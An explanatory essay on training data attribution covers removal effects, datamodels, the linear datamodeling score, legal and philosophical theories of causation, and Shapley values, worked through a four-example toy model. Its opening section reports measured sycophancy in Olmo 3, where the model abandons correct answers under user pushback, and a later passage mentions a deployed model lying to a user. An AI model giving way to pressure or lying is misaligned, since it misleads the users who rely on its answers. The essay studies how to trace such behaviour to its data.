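# What It Means for a Training Example to Be Responsible for a Model's Behavior

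## What is being asked when a behavior is traced to training data

Training data attribution methods score the examples a machine-learning model learned from by how responsible they are for something the model does. Researchers apply these methods to language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to explain behavior such as reciting a passage, making a false claim, flattering someone or lying. Developers can use the scores to look for data that taught a model a bad habit, then delete or correct that data. But "responsible" has several meanings, and an example that is responsible in one sense may not be responsible in another.

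A model answers a factual question correctly, the user replies, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the model switches to a wrong answer. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users where they need correcting. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured it in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model first answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 different wordings. The model gave way in 12% of cases at one point in its training and in 32% after the next stage. Anyone who wants to fix this behavior will ask which training examples taught the model to give way.

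### How examples act on a model

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For next-token prediction, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

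L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is the average, over the N tokens of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds about 0.69 to the sum. One to which it gave 1/100 adds about 4.6.

The gradient of a quantity gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that quantity fastest, and the rate of that increase. The training program computes the gradient of the loss L on a batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. An example affects the model only through such steps. Its effect depends on where all the earlier steps have left the parameters, and later steps may undo it or build on it, so the finished parameters do not show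 what each example contributed.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. In the OLMo 2 runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the program saved one every 200 to 1,000 updates, and each stage of training began from the final checkpoint of the previous one.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training stages as pretraining on raw text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences, sometimes with a further round of reinforcement learning. What counts as an "example" changes from stage to stage.

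In pretraining, a training example is a passage of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of such text, then on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage meant to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an example is a prompt x with an answer y to imitate. The loss has the same form as before but counts only the answer's tokens. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

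Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses a prompt with two answers, a chosen one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The loss on such a pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move away from the reference copy. A gradient step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The model therefore learns from the contrast between the two answers, which a reader may miss by looking at only one of them.

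In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, which did not exist when training began. Each answer is scored by a reward, which may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or, in the last stage of Olmo 3, from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical result is right.

Ettinger and colleagues released the data and intermediate checkpoints for all of these stages, so outsiders can compare the model just before and just after training on a given dataset. Yang and colleagues point out that most open models lack such a record. As a result, much of the evidence on attribution comes from a few model families.

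### The three parts of a responsibility claim

Suppose someone reports that one particular preference pair is responsible for the model's giving way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that such a report has a definite meaning only relative to three choices: a behavior measure B, a change P to the example, and a training process T that turns the change into a new model. They define the influence of example k on a query q, the input whose behavior is to be explained, as

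I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ) ],

where θ is the actual model and θₖ the model that T would have produced under the change P. The E is an average over chance in training or evaluation. If the change is removal, an example that supported the behavior gets a negative value, because taking it away lowers B.

The behavior measure is the number used to represent the behavior. Sycophancy, for example, can be measured by the rate of flipped answers or by the loss on one particular reply, and a training example can matter for one measure and hardly at all for the other. The choice of measure can even change which training stage seems responsible. Blank and colleagues found that the flip rate more than doubled between SFT and DPO, while Yang and colleagues, using three other sycophancy benchmarks on the same 7B model, found that DPO added only 2 to 4 percentage points to scores that were already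 high.

Gradient methods also need a measure that varies smoothly with the parameters. A count of flipped answers does not, so researchers substitute a measure that does. Luo and colleagues, who studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, scored training examples by their estimated effect on the average log-probability of target answers to 300 queries. They then judged the retrained models by how often those models declined to answer. A result about the log-probability applies to the behavior only to the extent that the two change together.

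Most people picture the change to a training example as removal, but one can also give the example less weight in the loss, or keep the prompt and rewrite the answer. Luo and colleagues compared deletion, doubled weight and rewriting on the same examples, 2.5% of the SFT data, in four open models. Deletion and doubled weight had weak effects that sometimes ran in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers substantially raised or lowered the rate of declining, as intended. Deleting a set of examples can therefore matter very little even when correcting the same examples would matter a great deal. But the effect of correction comes partly from the new text, which teaches something the original never did. Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples as a comparison, and they do not treat the effect of rewriting as a measure of what the original answer contributed.

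The training process is the part of the question that people most often leave unspecified. The strictest choice is to retrain from the beginning. Repeating only the stage in which the example appeared, starting from the checkpoint before that stage, takes less compute, and applying a single gradient step to the finished model takes even less. The answers can differ because the remaining examples can make up for the missing one during a full retraining but not in a single step. The choice usually depends on the compute required. Ettinger and colleagues put the base training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 47 days on as many as 1,024 GPUs, which is impractical to repeat for each suspect document. Chance also affects the result, since two runs on identical data in a different order end at different parameters. Luo and colleagues kept the order fixed across their runs for this reason.

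Specifying all three parts makes it possible to say why two attribution methods disagree. They may estimate different quantities, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch, or they may estimate the same quantity and at least one does so badly, which is approximation error. More computing power helps only with approximation error. In small models where Li and colleagues could calculate the answers exactly, a different choice of measure, change or process could still reorder the examples.

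### Four notions of responsibility

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution in a way typical of the field, as estimating how a model's output would change if one removed or reweighted a training example. People who see the results may not interpret them this way. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) imagine an image classifier that labels a cat a carnivore, and an attribution method that explains the label with a training picture of a tiger. The method doesn't specify how the picture is relevant, so one reader takes it as a similar case, while another takes it as a claim about how the model would have labeled the cat if the picture had been missing from the training data.

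Four notions of responsibility are in common use. Under the removal notion, an example is responsible for a behavior if retraining the model without it would change the behavior. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this as the natural ground truth and other scores as relaxations of it. Under the gradient notion, an example is responsible if its gradient pushed the parameters toward the behavior. Under the similarity notion, an example is responsible if it and the output produce similar internal activations in the model. Under the memorization notion, an example is responsible if the model's handling of it depends on having trained on that example, as when a model recites a passage that it could not have pieced together from other sources.

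Removal and gradient scores estimate what training did or would have done. Similarity scores measure how closely a finished model represents two texts, which can be close whether or not either one shaped the model's behavior. Further argument is therefore needed to show that a similar training example caused the behavior.

### Causes and blame

None of these notions is about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility with two cases. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch may not deserve blame if they had no reason to expect it.

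Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* distinguishes blame from causal responsibility by taking into account what the agent knew. It defines blame as the causal responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given the agent's beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets causes the death and has responsibility 1, while the other nine have responsibility 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that this definition still omits the agent's intentions and other options, both of which a moral verdict seems to need.

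A training example has no knowledge or intentions, so it cannot be blamed. The person who wrote the text, the annotator who preferred the flattering answer or the developer who picked the dataset may be to blame, depending on what they could have foreseen. For example, Yang and colleagues find that sycophancy is largely in place before preference training, and they suggest that developers' choices of data may therefore be more responsible for it than human preferences are. The finding is causal, but the suggestion also requires a premise about who controlled the data and, if it is meant as blame, another about what those people had reason to expect.

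### A model with four examples

We can't compute exact answers for a large language model, so it helps to study one we can solve by hand. The model here has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and learns from four examples. For an input x, it outputs f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

| Example | Input | Label | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | |
| A′ | (1, 0) | 1 | exact copy of A |
| B | (1, 0) | 0 | same input as A, different label |
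| M | (0, 3) | 3 | the only example that involves w₂ |

Training minimizes half the summed squared error plus half the squared length of w:

L(w) = ½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ − 1)² + w₁² + (3w₂ − 3)²] + ½(w₁² + w₂²).

The final term penalizes large weights, which gives L exactly one minimum. Training again therefore leads to the same result, whatever the order of the data or the starting point. For the same reason, Li and colleagues used a penalized model with a single optimum in their controlled experiments.

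At the minimum the slope of L is zero along each weight:

∂L/∂w₁ = 2(w₁ − 1) + w₁ + w₁ = 4w₁ − 2 = 0, so w₁ = 1/2;

∂L/∂w₂ = 3(3w₂ − 3) + w₂ = 10w₂ − 9 = 0, so w₂ = 9/10.

The trained model is w = (1/2, 9/10). The penalty has the same effect on w₁ as one more example with input (1, 0) and label 0, so w₁ is the average of 1, 1, 0 and 0. It also pulls w₂ slightly below 1, the value that would fit M perfectly.

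The query is q = (1, 0), and the behavior measure is the model's output there, f(q) = 1/2. Retraining means minimizing L exactly on the altered data. One can think of q as the user's challenge, label 1 as giving way, label 0 as standing firm, and M as a lesson in some unrelated skill.

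## Removing an example and training again

The removal effect of an example is the change in the behavior measure when one leaves the example out and trains again. To find it, one trains on the full dataset D, trains again without example k, and subtracts the second measurement from the first:

R(q, k) = B(q; θ(D)) − B(q; θ(D∖k)).

Here θ(D) stands for the parameters that training on D produces, and D∖k is D without k. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by the same subtraction. The sign is the opposite of that in I(q, k), so an example that supported the behavior now gets a positive number.

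In the four-example model, w₁ is the average of the labels on input (1, 0) and one extra 0 from the penalty. Leaving out A gives (1 + 0 + 0)/3, and the other cases work the same way.

| Example left out | f(q) after retraining | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 − 1/3 = +1/6 |
| A′ | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| B | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| M | 1/2 | 0 |

If label 1 means giving way to the user, A and A′ each pushed the model toward giving way, B pushed it the other way, and M made no difference on this query. On the query (0, 1), however, M has a removal effect of 9/10, because w₂ drops from 9/10 to 0 without it.

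Researchers usually judge attribution scores that take less computation against the removal effect, mainly because anyone with enough computing power can check it. Its definition doesn't involve gradients or activations, so it doesn't favor one kind of method. It also matches a decision developers face when they consider deleting data before the next training run. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) argue that an attribution method is useful insofar as it correctly predicts what training on different data would do. They consider two other tests weaker. Inspecting the top-ranked examples is subjective, and two images can look alike even if one has little effect on the model's output on the other. Success at a side task, such as finding mislabeled data, depends too much on the details of that task.

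### One run or the average over runs

Unlike the four-example model, a neural network depends on chance as well as on its data. A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the order of the data and any random starting parameters.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports several fine-tuning runs of a language model that differed only in the seed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which is the only source of error that a paper with one run per setup can account for. So if someone trains once with an example and once without it, the difference between the two models combines the effect of the example with random variation between runs.

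"What did this example do to this model?" and "What does this example do on average over runs?" are therefore different questions. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate them with a short piece of algebra. Let f be the output of one run on an altered dataset, and let f̂ be a prediction of it from the data alone. The expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

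A better attribution method can shrink the first term to zero, but no method that uses only the data can reduce the second, which is the variance between runs. To study one particular model, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of chance. This removes the second term, so there is a definite answer to how that model would have turned out without the example. Averaging these answers over many seeds gives the average outcome without the example, but it doesn't determine the outcome of any one run.

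Someone investigating why a deployed model lied to a user needs to know the effect of removing an example from that model's training run, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect across seeds, since the next run will have a new seed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training routines are not smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the weight of one example can change the output erratically. With such a routine, leaving almost any example out of a single run might change the model's answer to a borderline question. That effect would be real, but it would reveal little about what the example taught. One could check for this by removing unrelated examples under the same seed and seeing whether the output changes as much.

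### Effects that the average misses

An example can also change how much the outcome varies from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models. They define the distributional influence of an example as the difference between the distribution of the behavior measure over runs with the example and the distribution over runs without it. Let X be the outcome of a run with the example and Y the outcome of a run without it. They consider three ways to measure the difference:

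- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y);
- variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X);
- Wasserstein influence, W₂(X, Y).

Mean influence is the removal effect averaged over runs. Variance influence is positive if removing the example makes the outcome less predictable. The Wasserstein distance W₂ measures how far the outcomes in one distribution must move to match the other. When the behavior measure is a single number and there are equally many runs with and without the example, one can compute W₂ by sorting both lists of outcomes, pairing them in order, and taking the square root of the average squared gap.

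Suppose a model gives way to the user in 30% of cases in every run that includes a certain example. Without the example, half of the runs produce a model that gives way in 10% of cases, and the other half produce one that does so in 50%. The example's mean influence is zero, but removing it raises the standard deviation across runs from 0 to 20 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also 20 points.

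Mlodozeniec and colleagues show a real case in a small regression problem, where a network fits a curve to a few dozen points. For one test input, removing the point they label x₃₀ shifted the network's mean output most, so x₃₀ is the most influential point by the usual standard. By Wasserstein distance, the most influential point is x₃₁, whose removal moved the mean only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs.

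They also checked how often the measures disagree. They drew 20 random subsets of the training data, each leaving out 10% of it, trained 50 networks on each subset, and ranked the subsets by how much the outcome changed under each measure. The top tenth by mean shared 47% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance on a concrete-strength task, and 54% on a handwritten-digit task. The overlap between mean and variance was 8% and 11% on the same tasks, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because 50 runs estimate a variance only to within about 20%. Still, a ranking by mean seems to be a poor guide to which data make a model's behavior unpredictable.

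### How small a single removal is

Suppose we train a model n times with an example and n times without it, using independent seeds, and the outcome has standard deviation σ across runs. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An effect of size δ reaches two standard errors only when n is at least 8(σ/δ)². If δ is a tenth of σ, that means 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

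Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured this problem in an appendix. They trained a small network on the concrete data, removed single examples, and compared the retrained outputs with the predictions of a gradient method. In individual runs, the correlation was close to zero because the effect of removing one example was tiny compared with the variation between runs. Earlier researchers had seen similar results and concluded that such methods cannot predict this effect. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over seeds before comparing, the correlation rose, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds per dataset.

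Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a similar test on a language model. They used 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text as the training set and picked 50 of them at random before computing any attribution scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, once on all the passages and once with each of the 50 left out in turn, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. They measured behavior as the model's loss on each of 487 other passages. All runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order, so subtracting one run's loss from another's cancels some of the random variation.

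They then tested whether two gradient-based methods ranked the 50 removals in the right order. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Averaged over the 487 queries, their own method, LoRIF, reached 0.40 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408), and an older method, LoGRA, reached 0.36 (0.353 to 0.377). The intervals do not overlap, but they account only for the choice of queries. The measured effects are averages over 50 seeds and still contain noise, so it is unclear how much of LoRIF's shortfall from 1 is due to the method and how much to noise in the measurements.

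Both experiments were very small. In the GPT2-small test, each passage made up about 0.1% of the training data, and a document in a pretraining corpus makes up a far smaller share. Measuring all 1,024 passages the same way, instead of 50, would have taken 51,250 runs.

### Datamodels

Removing one example at a time wastes most of the information in each run. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead trained many models on random subsets of the data and fitted a simple formula to the results. The formula, which they call a datamodel, predicts the output on one fixed query from the list of examples in the subset. In its linear form it is

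g(S) = c₀ + Σ cᵢ, summed over the examples i in S.

Each weight cᵢ estimates how much the presence of example i adds to the output. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues minimized the squared error of g over all the trained models, plus a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because there may be tens of thousands of weights to fit. Fitting g to 300,000 trained models without the penalty gave worse predictions than fitting it to 10,000 with the penalty.

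The gain in efficiency comes from using every run to measure the effect of every example. If each subset contains half of the data, each example is present in about half of the runs, so 300,000 runs provide about 150,000 with it and 150,000 without it.

Ilyas and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of these photographs. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, and a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day. They predicted the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted and true average margins was above 0.99.

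That result is for random subsets, but people who trace a behavior want to remove particular examples. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also chose sets of 10 to 1,280 training images that various methods had flagged as important for a test image, removed each set from the full data, and retrained. The predicted and true effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images. A plain sum works surprisingly well for something as complicated as training a neural network. However, these are small image classifiers, and the result may not carry over to language models.

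A datamodel weight is also not quite the same as a removal effect. The four-example model has only six subsets of size two, so we can fit the datamodel by hand, without the penalty on the weights. Because every subset has the same size, the data leave one constant undetermined, which we fix by setting the weight of M to zero. The best fit then has c₀ = 2/9, a weight of 1/4 for each of A and A′, and a weight of −1/6 for B.

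| Subset | f(q) after retraining | Datamodel | Sum of removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| M and either A or A′ | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| B and either A or A′ | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0 |
| B and M | 0 | 0.06 | −0.17 |

A has a weight of 1/4 here but a removal effect of 1/6. The weight measures what A adds to a dataset half the size, where A's copy is often missing, while the removal effect measures what A adds when every other example is present. Ilyas and colleagues also found that datamodels fitted to subsets of different sizes behave differently, and that those fitted at each size predict some kinds of removal better than others.

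### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues turned the same idea into a test for any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one

1. draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size;
2. trains a model on each subset and records its output on the query;
3. predicts each output by adding up the method's scores for the examples in that subset;
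4. takes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs, and averages it over many queries.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS). That is far fewer than a datamodel needs, because the LDS uses the models only to evaluate attribution scores, not to produce them. Park and colleagues describe datamodels as a kind of "oracle" that predicts well but often takes too much compute to be practical. The LDS has since become the standard way to compare attribution methods.

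A method can have a high LDS, because it ranks examples well, and still be badly wrong about how much the behavior would change. In the table, the sums of removal effects put the subsets in the same order as retraining does, so removal effects have a perfect LDS of 1, but every sum is too low by 1/3 or 1/6. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not change the LDS. Adding up scores also assumes that examples contribute independently, which copies such as A and A′ do not. Since the subsets usually leave out a large share of the data, the LDS tests predictions about large random removals, and a method that predicts those well may not predict the effect of removing a single suspicious document. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that the LDS measures only shifts in the mean, and they recommend a version that uses the Wasserstein distance.

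Chance affects the LDS too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes, and let R be the number of runs per subset. For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the measured score is

measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R).

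They estimated λ at 3.43 for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With the common choice of five runs per subset, a method that predicted every average output perfectly would therefore score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, against 0.98 and 0.96 on the two language tasks. Drawing more subsets doesn't raise these scores, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of subsets. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-run scores with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings. Without such a correction, scores from different datasets or different numbers of runs are not comparable.

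### What else changes when an example goes

In practice, removing an example always changes something else about training. The removal leaves a gap in the example's batch, and if later examples move up to fill it, every later batch changes too. Li, Le and colleagues left the gap open in their 2,550 runs, so one batch per pass through the data had seven examples instead of eight. If the program averages the loss over a batch, each of those seven counts for 1/7 of that step instead of 1/8.

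The length of training raises a similar problem. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, removing examples also reduces the number of training steps. In a separate experiment, Li, Le and colleagues removed up to a quarter of a larger training set, and they caution that the change from the full-data model includes the effect of this shorter training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the number of steps constant, so the model trained on the remaining examples more often. Both choices are defensible, but they define slightly different removal effects.

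The size of the dataset can also matter. If the four-example model is trained on the average squared error instead of the sum, with the same penalty, the weight w₁ is 2/7 with all four examples and 1/3 without M. M then has a removal effect of −1/21 on an unrelated query, because removing it gives each remaining example a larger share of the average. That is more than half the size of A's effect in the same setup, 3/35. In a dataset of millions, this side effect is tiny, but so is the effect one hopes to measure. Comparing against the removal of random examples would show how much of a measured effect comes from shrinking the data.

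Replacing an example keeps the training set the same size, but the result then depends on the replacement. If someone changes A's label from 1 to 0 in the original model, f(q) falls to 1/4, whereas removing A lowers it only to 1/3, because relabeling also adds an example labeled 0. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make classifiers fail by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, but mislabeling 35 was enough. This fits with Luo and colleagues' comparison of rewriting and deletion in language models. A developer who plans to correct bad examples therefore needs a different measurement from one who plans to delete them.

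The largest obstacle is computing time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base training of their 32-billion-parameter model took 47 days. At that rate, 2,550 runs would occupy the same cluster for almost 330 years. Li, Le and colleagues considered repeated retraining infeasible even for fine-tuning models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. For those models, they took the examples that a method ranked highest, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and checked whether the target answer became more probable. This test shows how a little more of the same data changes a finished model, but not how the model would have behaved without that data. Claims about removal in the largest models therefore rest on experiments with smaller models or on estimates that nobody has checked by retraining.

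## When several examples would each have been enough

Even an exact removal effect can mislead when several examples teach the same thing. In the four-example model, A and its copy A′ each have a removal effect of 1/6, but removing both lowers the output by the full 1/2, because training on B and M alone gives w₁ = 0/2 = 0. Someone who tested A and A′ one at a time might expect a drop of only 1/3.

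The group removal effect of a set G is the change in the behavior measure when one leaves out all of G and trains again:

R(q, G) = B(q; θ(D)) − B(q; θ(D∖G)).

The effect of removing both A and A′ is one and a half times the sum of their individual effects. The two are redundant, so when only one is removed, the other makes up for much of the loss. Each therefore looks less important than it would if the other had never been in the training data.

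With a yes-or-no behavior, the individual effects can be zero. Suppose we say that the model gives way whenever f(q) is at least 0.3. With all four examples, f(q) is 1/2, so the model gives way. Removing only A or only A′ lowers f(q) to 1/3, which doesn't change the behavior. Removing both makes the model stop giving way. Either copy is enough by itself, since f(q) is at least 1/3 for every subset of the data that contains A or A′.

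### The but-for test

Courts have long faced the same problem. Under the but-for test, speeding caused a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes this test as the standard one in law. The removal notion of responsibility applies it to training data. Philosophers call such accounts of causation counterfactual because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. David Lewis had long defended counterfactual accounts, but in *Causation as Influence* (2004) he conceded that the simplest version "breaks down in cases of redundant causation".

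Halpern illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, and her throw fails the but-for test. Most people would still say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. In overdetermination, by contrast, both causes contribute to the effect, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. A and A′ overdetermine the output, because the minimum of the loss does not depend on the order of the examples.

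A neural network learns from its examples in sequence, so preemption is possible there too. If the model has already learned to give way from an early example, a later copy may produce little loss, a small gradient and hardly any change in the parameters. Removing either one alone and retraining could then lead to nearly the same model, even though the original model learned the behavior almost entirely from the early example. To tell the two examples apart, we need a record of the training run as well as the results of retraining.

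The legal scholar Richard Wright, developing an idea of Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed a test that handles overdetermination better, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the formulation given in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014), an event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. A passes because the set {A, B, M} produces an output of 1/3, which is enough for the model to give way, while {B, M} produces 0. A′ passes for the same reason. M and B fail because adding either of them never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

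The test also covers cases in which no single contribution would have been enough. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners each released a little sewage into a creek. No discharge would have done harm alone, and probably none was necessary, but together they made the plaintiff's land useless. The court held that all the owners had caused the injury. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly do so once they learn of it. However, Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that the related notion of a "causal set" lets courts find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm. The mill owners' conduct fits that description, as would most documents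 in a pretraining corpus.

Halpern has a different complaint, that NESS leaves "sufficient" undefined. If Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, it is unclear whether those two events are sufficient for her death, or whether one must add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. With training data the answer is fairly clear, because one can train a model on the set and check its output. The result still depends on what else the set contains. If the four-example model had a second copy of B, the output would be 2/5 with both A and A′, which is enough for giving way, but only 1/4 with A and not A′, which is too little. A would then be a but-for cause.

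### Degrees of responsibility

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test but changed the circumstances in which it is applied. They argue that an effect may not depend on its cause in the actual circumstances, but does depend on it "under certain contingencies", meaning in circumstances altered in some permitted way. If we remove A′, whether the model gives way depends on A, so A counts as a cause. Further conditions limit which contingencies are permitted, in order to exclude throws like Billy's, which would otherwise count as causes because whether the bottle breaks depends on them when Suzy doesn't throw.

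Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no verdict into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election that someone wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before one supporter's vote is decisive, so each has degree 1/6. At 1001–0 the degree is 1/501.

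In the four-example model, A is not a but-for cause of the model's giving way, but removing A′ would make it one. That is one change, so k = 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. A′ has the same degree, and B and M have 0.

These numbers depend on the cut-off we choose. If giving way meant an output of at least 0.4, removing A alone would end it, and A would have degree 1, although the training would be the same. Halpern admits the definition is naive and mentions several alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which falls much faster as k grows. Another counts how many different changes would make the cause decisive, and some evidence suggests people consider this when they assign responsibility. So it seems safer to use the degree to rank examples than to interpret its exact size.

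Whether a document counts as a cause also depends on which changes to the training data are allowed. Halpern discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, where 14 units cause an injury. Similarly, suppose two documents repeat a lesson 15 and 13 times, and a model picks up the lesson after 14 repetitions. If one can only keep or delete whole documents, the shorter document is not a cause, because the model learns the lesson whenever the longer one is kept and never when it is deleted. If one can also cut single passages, the shorter document becomes decisive when the longer one is cut to, say, four repetitions. A developer who filters documents and one who edits them could disagree about what caused the behavior without either being wrong.

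Halpern's 2015 paper proposed a stricter definition. When asking what would have happened without a cause, one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not change them. A is then no longer a cause by itself, because A′ would still produce the behavior if A were removed. The cause is the pair, and A is "part of a cause". This definition may be more useful for data attribution, since someone would have to delete both examples to remove the behavior.

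### The Shapley value

The degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make a cause decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players in which the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} are each responsible for an outcome. All three players have degree 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper proposes using the Shapley value instead, which takes every responsible group into account. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. In a game that either pair can win, player 3 has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each.

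To apply it to training data, let v(S) be the behavior measure after training on the subset S, and let n be the number of examples. The Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

summed over all subsets S that do not contain i, where |S| is the number of examples in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the examples in S come before i in a random order. So one can compute the same number by adding the examples in every possible order, noting how much the output changes when i joins, and averaging.

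Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(D) − v(∅), the whole difference between training on everything and training on nothing.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- Null player: an example that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if the behavior measure is the sum of two others, the values are the sums of the values for those two.

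M never changes f(q) in the four-example model, so its value is 0 and we can leave it out of the orders. With no data, the penalty sets both weights to 0, so v(∅) = 0. The other outputs are 1/2 for A or A′ alone, 0 for B alone, 2/3 for A with A′, 1/3 for B with either A or A′, and 1/2 for all three.

| Order | Added by A | Added by A′ | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
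| A, B, A′ | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| A′, A, B | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| A′, B, A | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| B, A, A′ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B, A′, A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average | 11/36 | 11/36 | −1/9 |

The values add up to 11/36 + 11/36 − 4/36 = 1/2, as efficiency requires. A's value is nearly twice its removal effect because the average includes the orders in which A is added before its copy.

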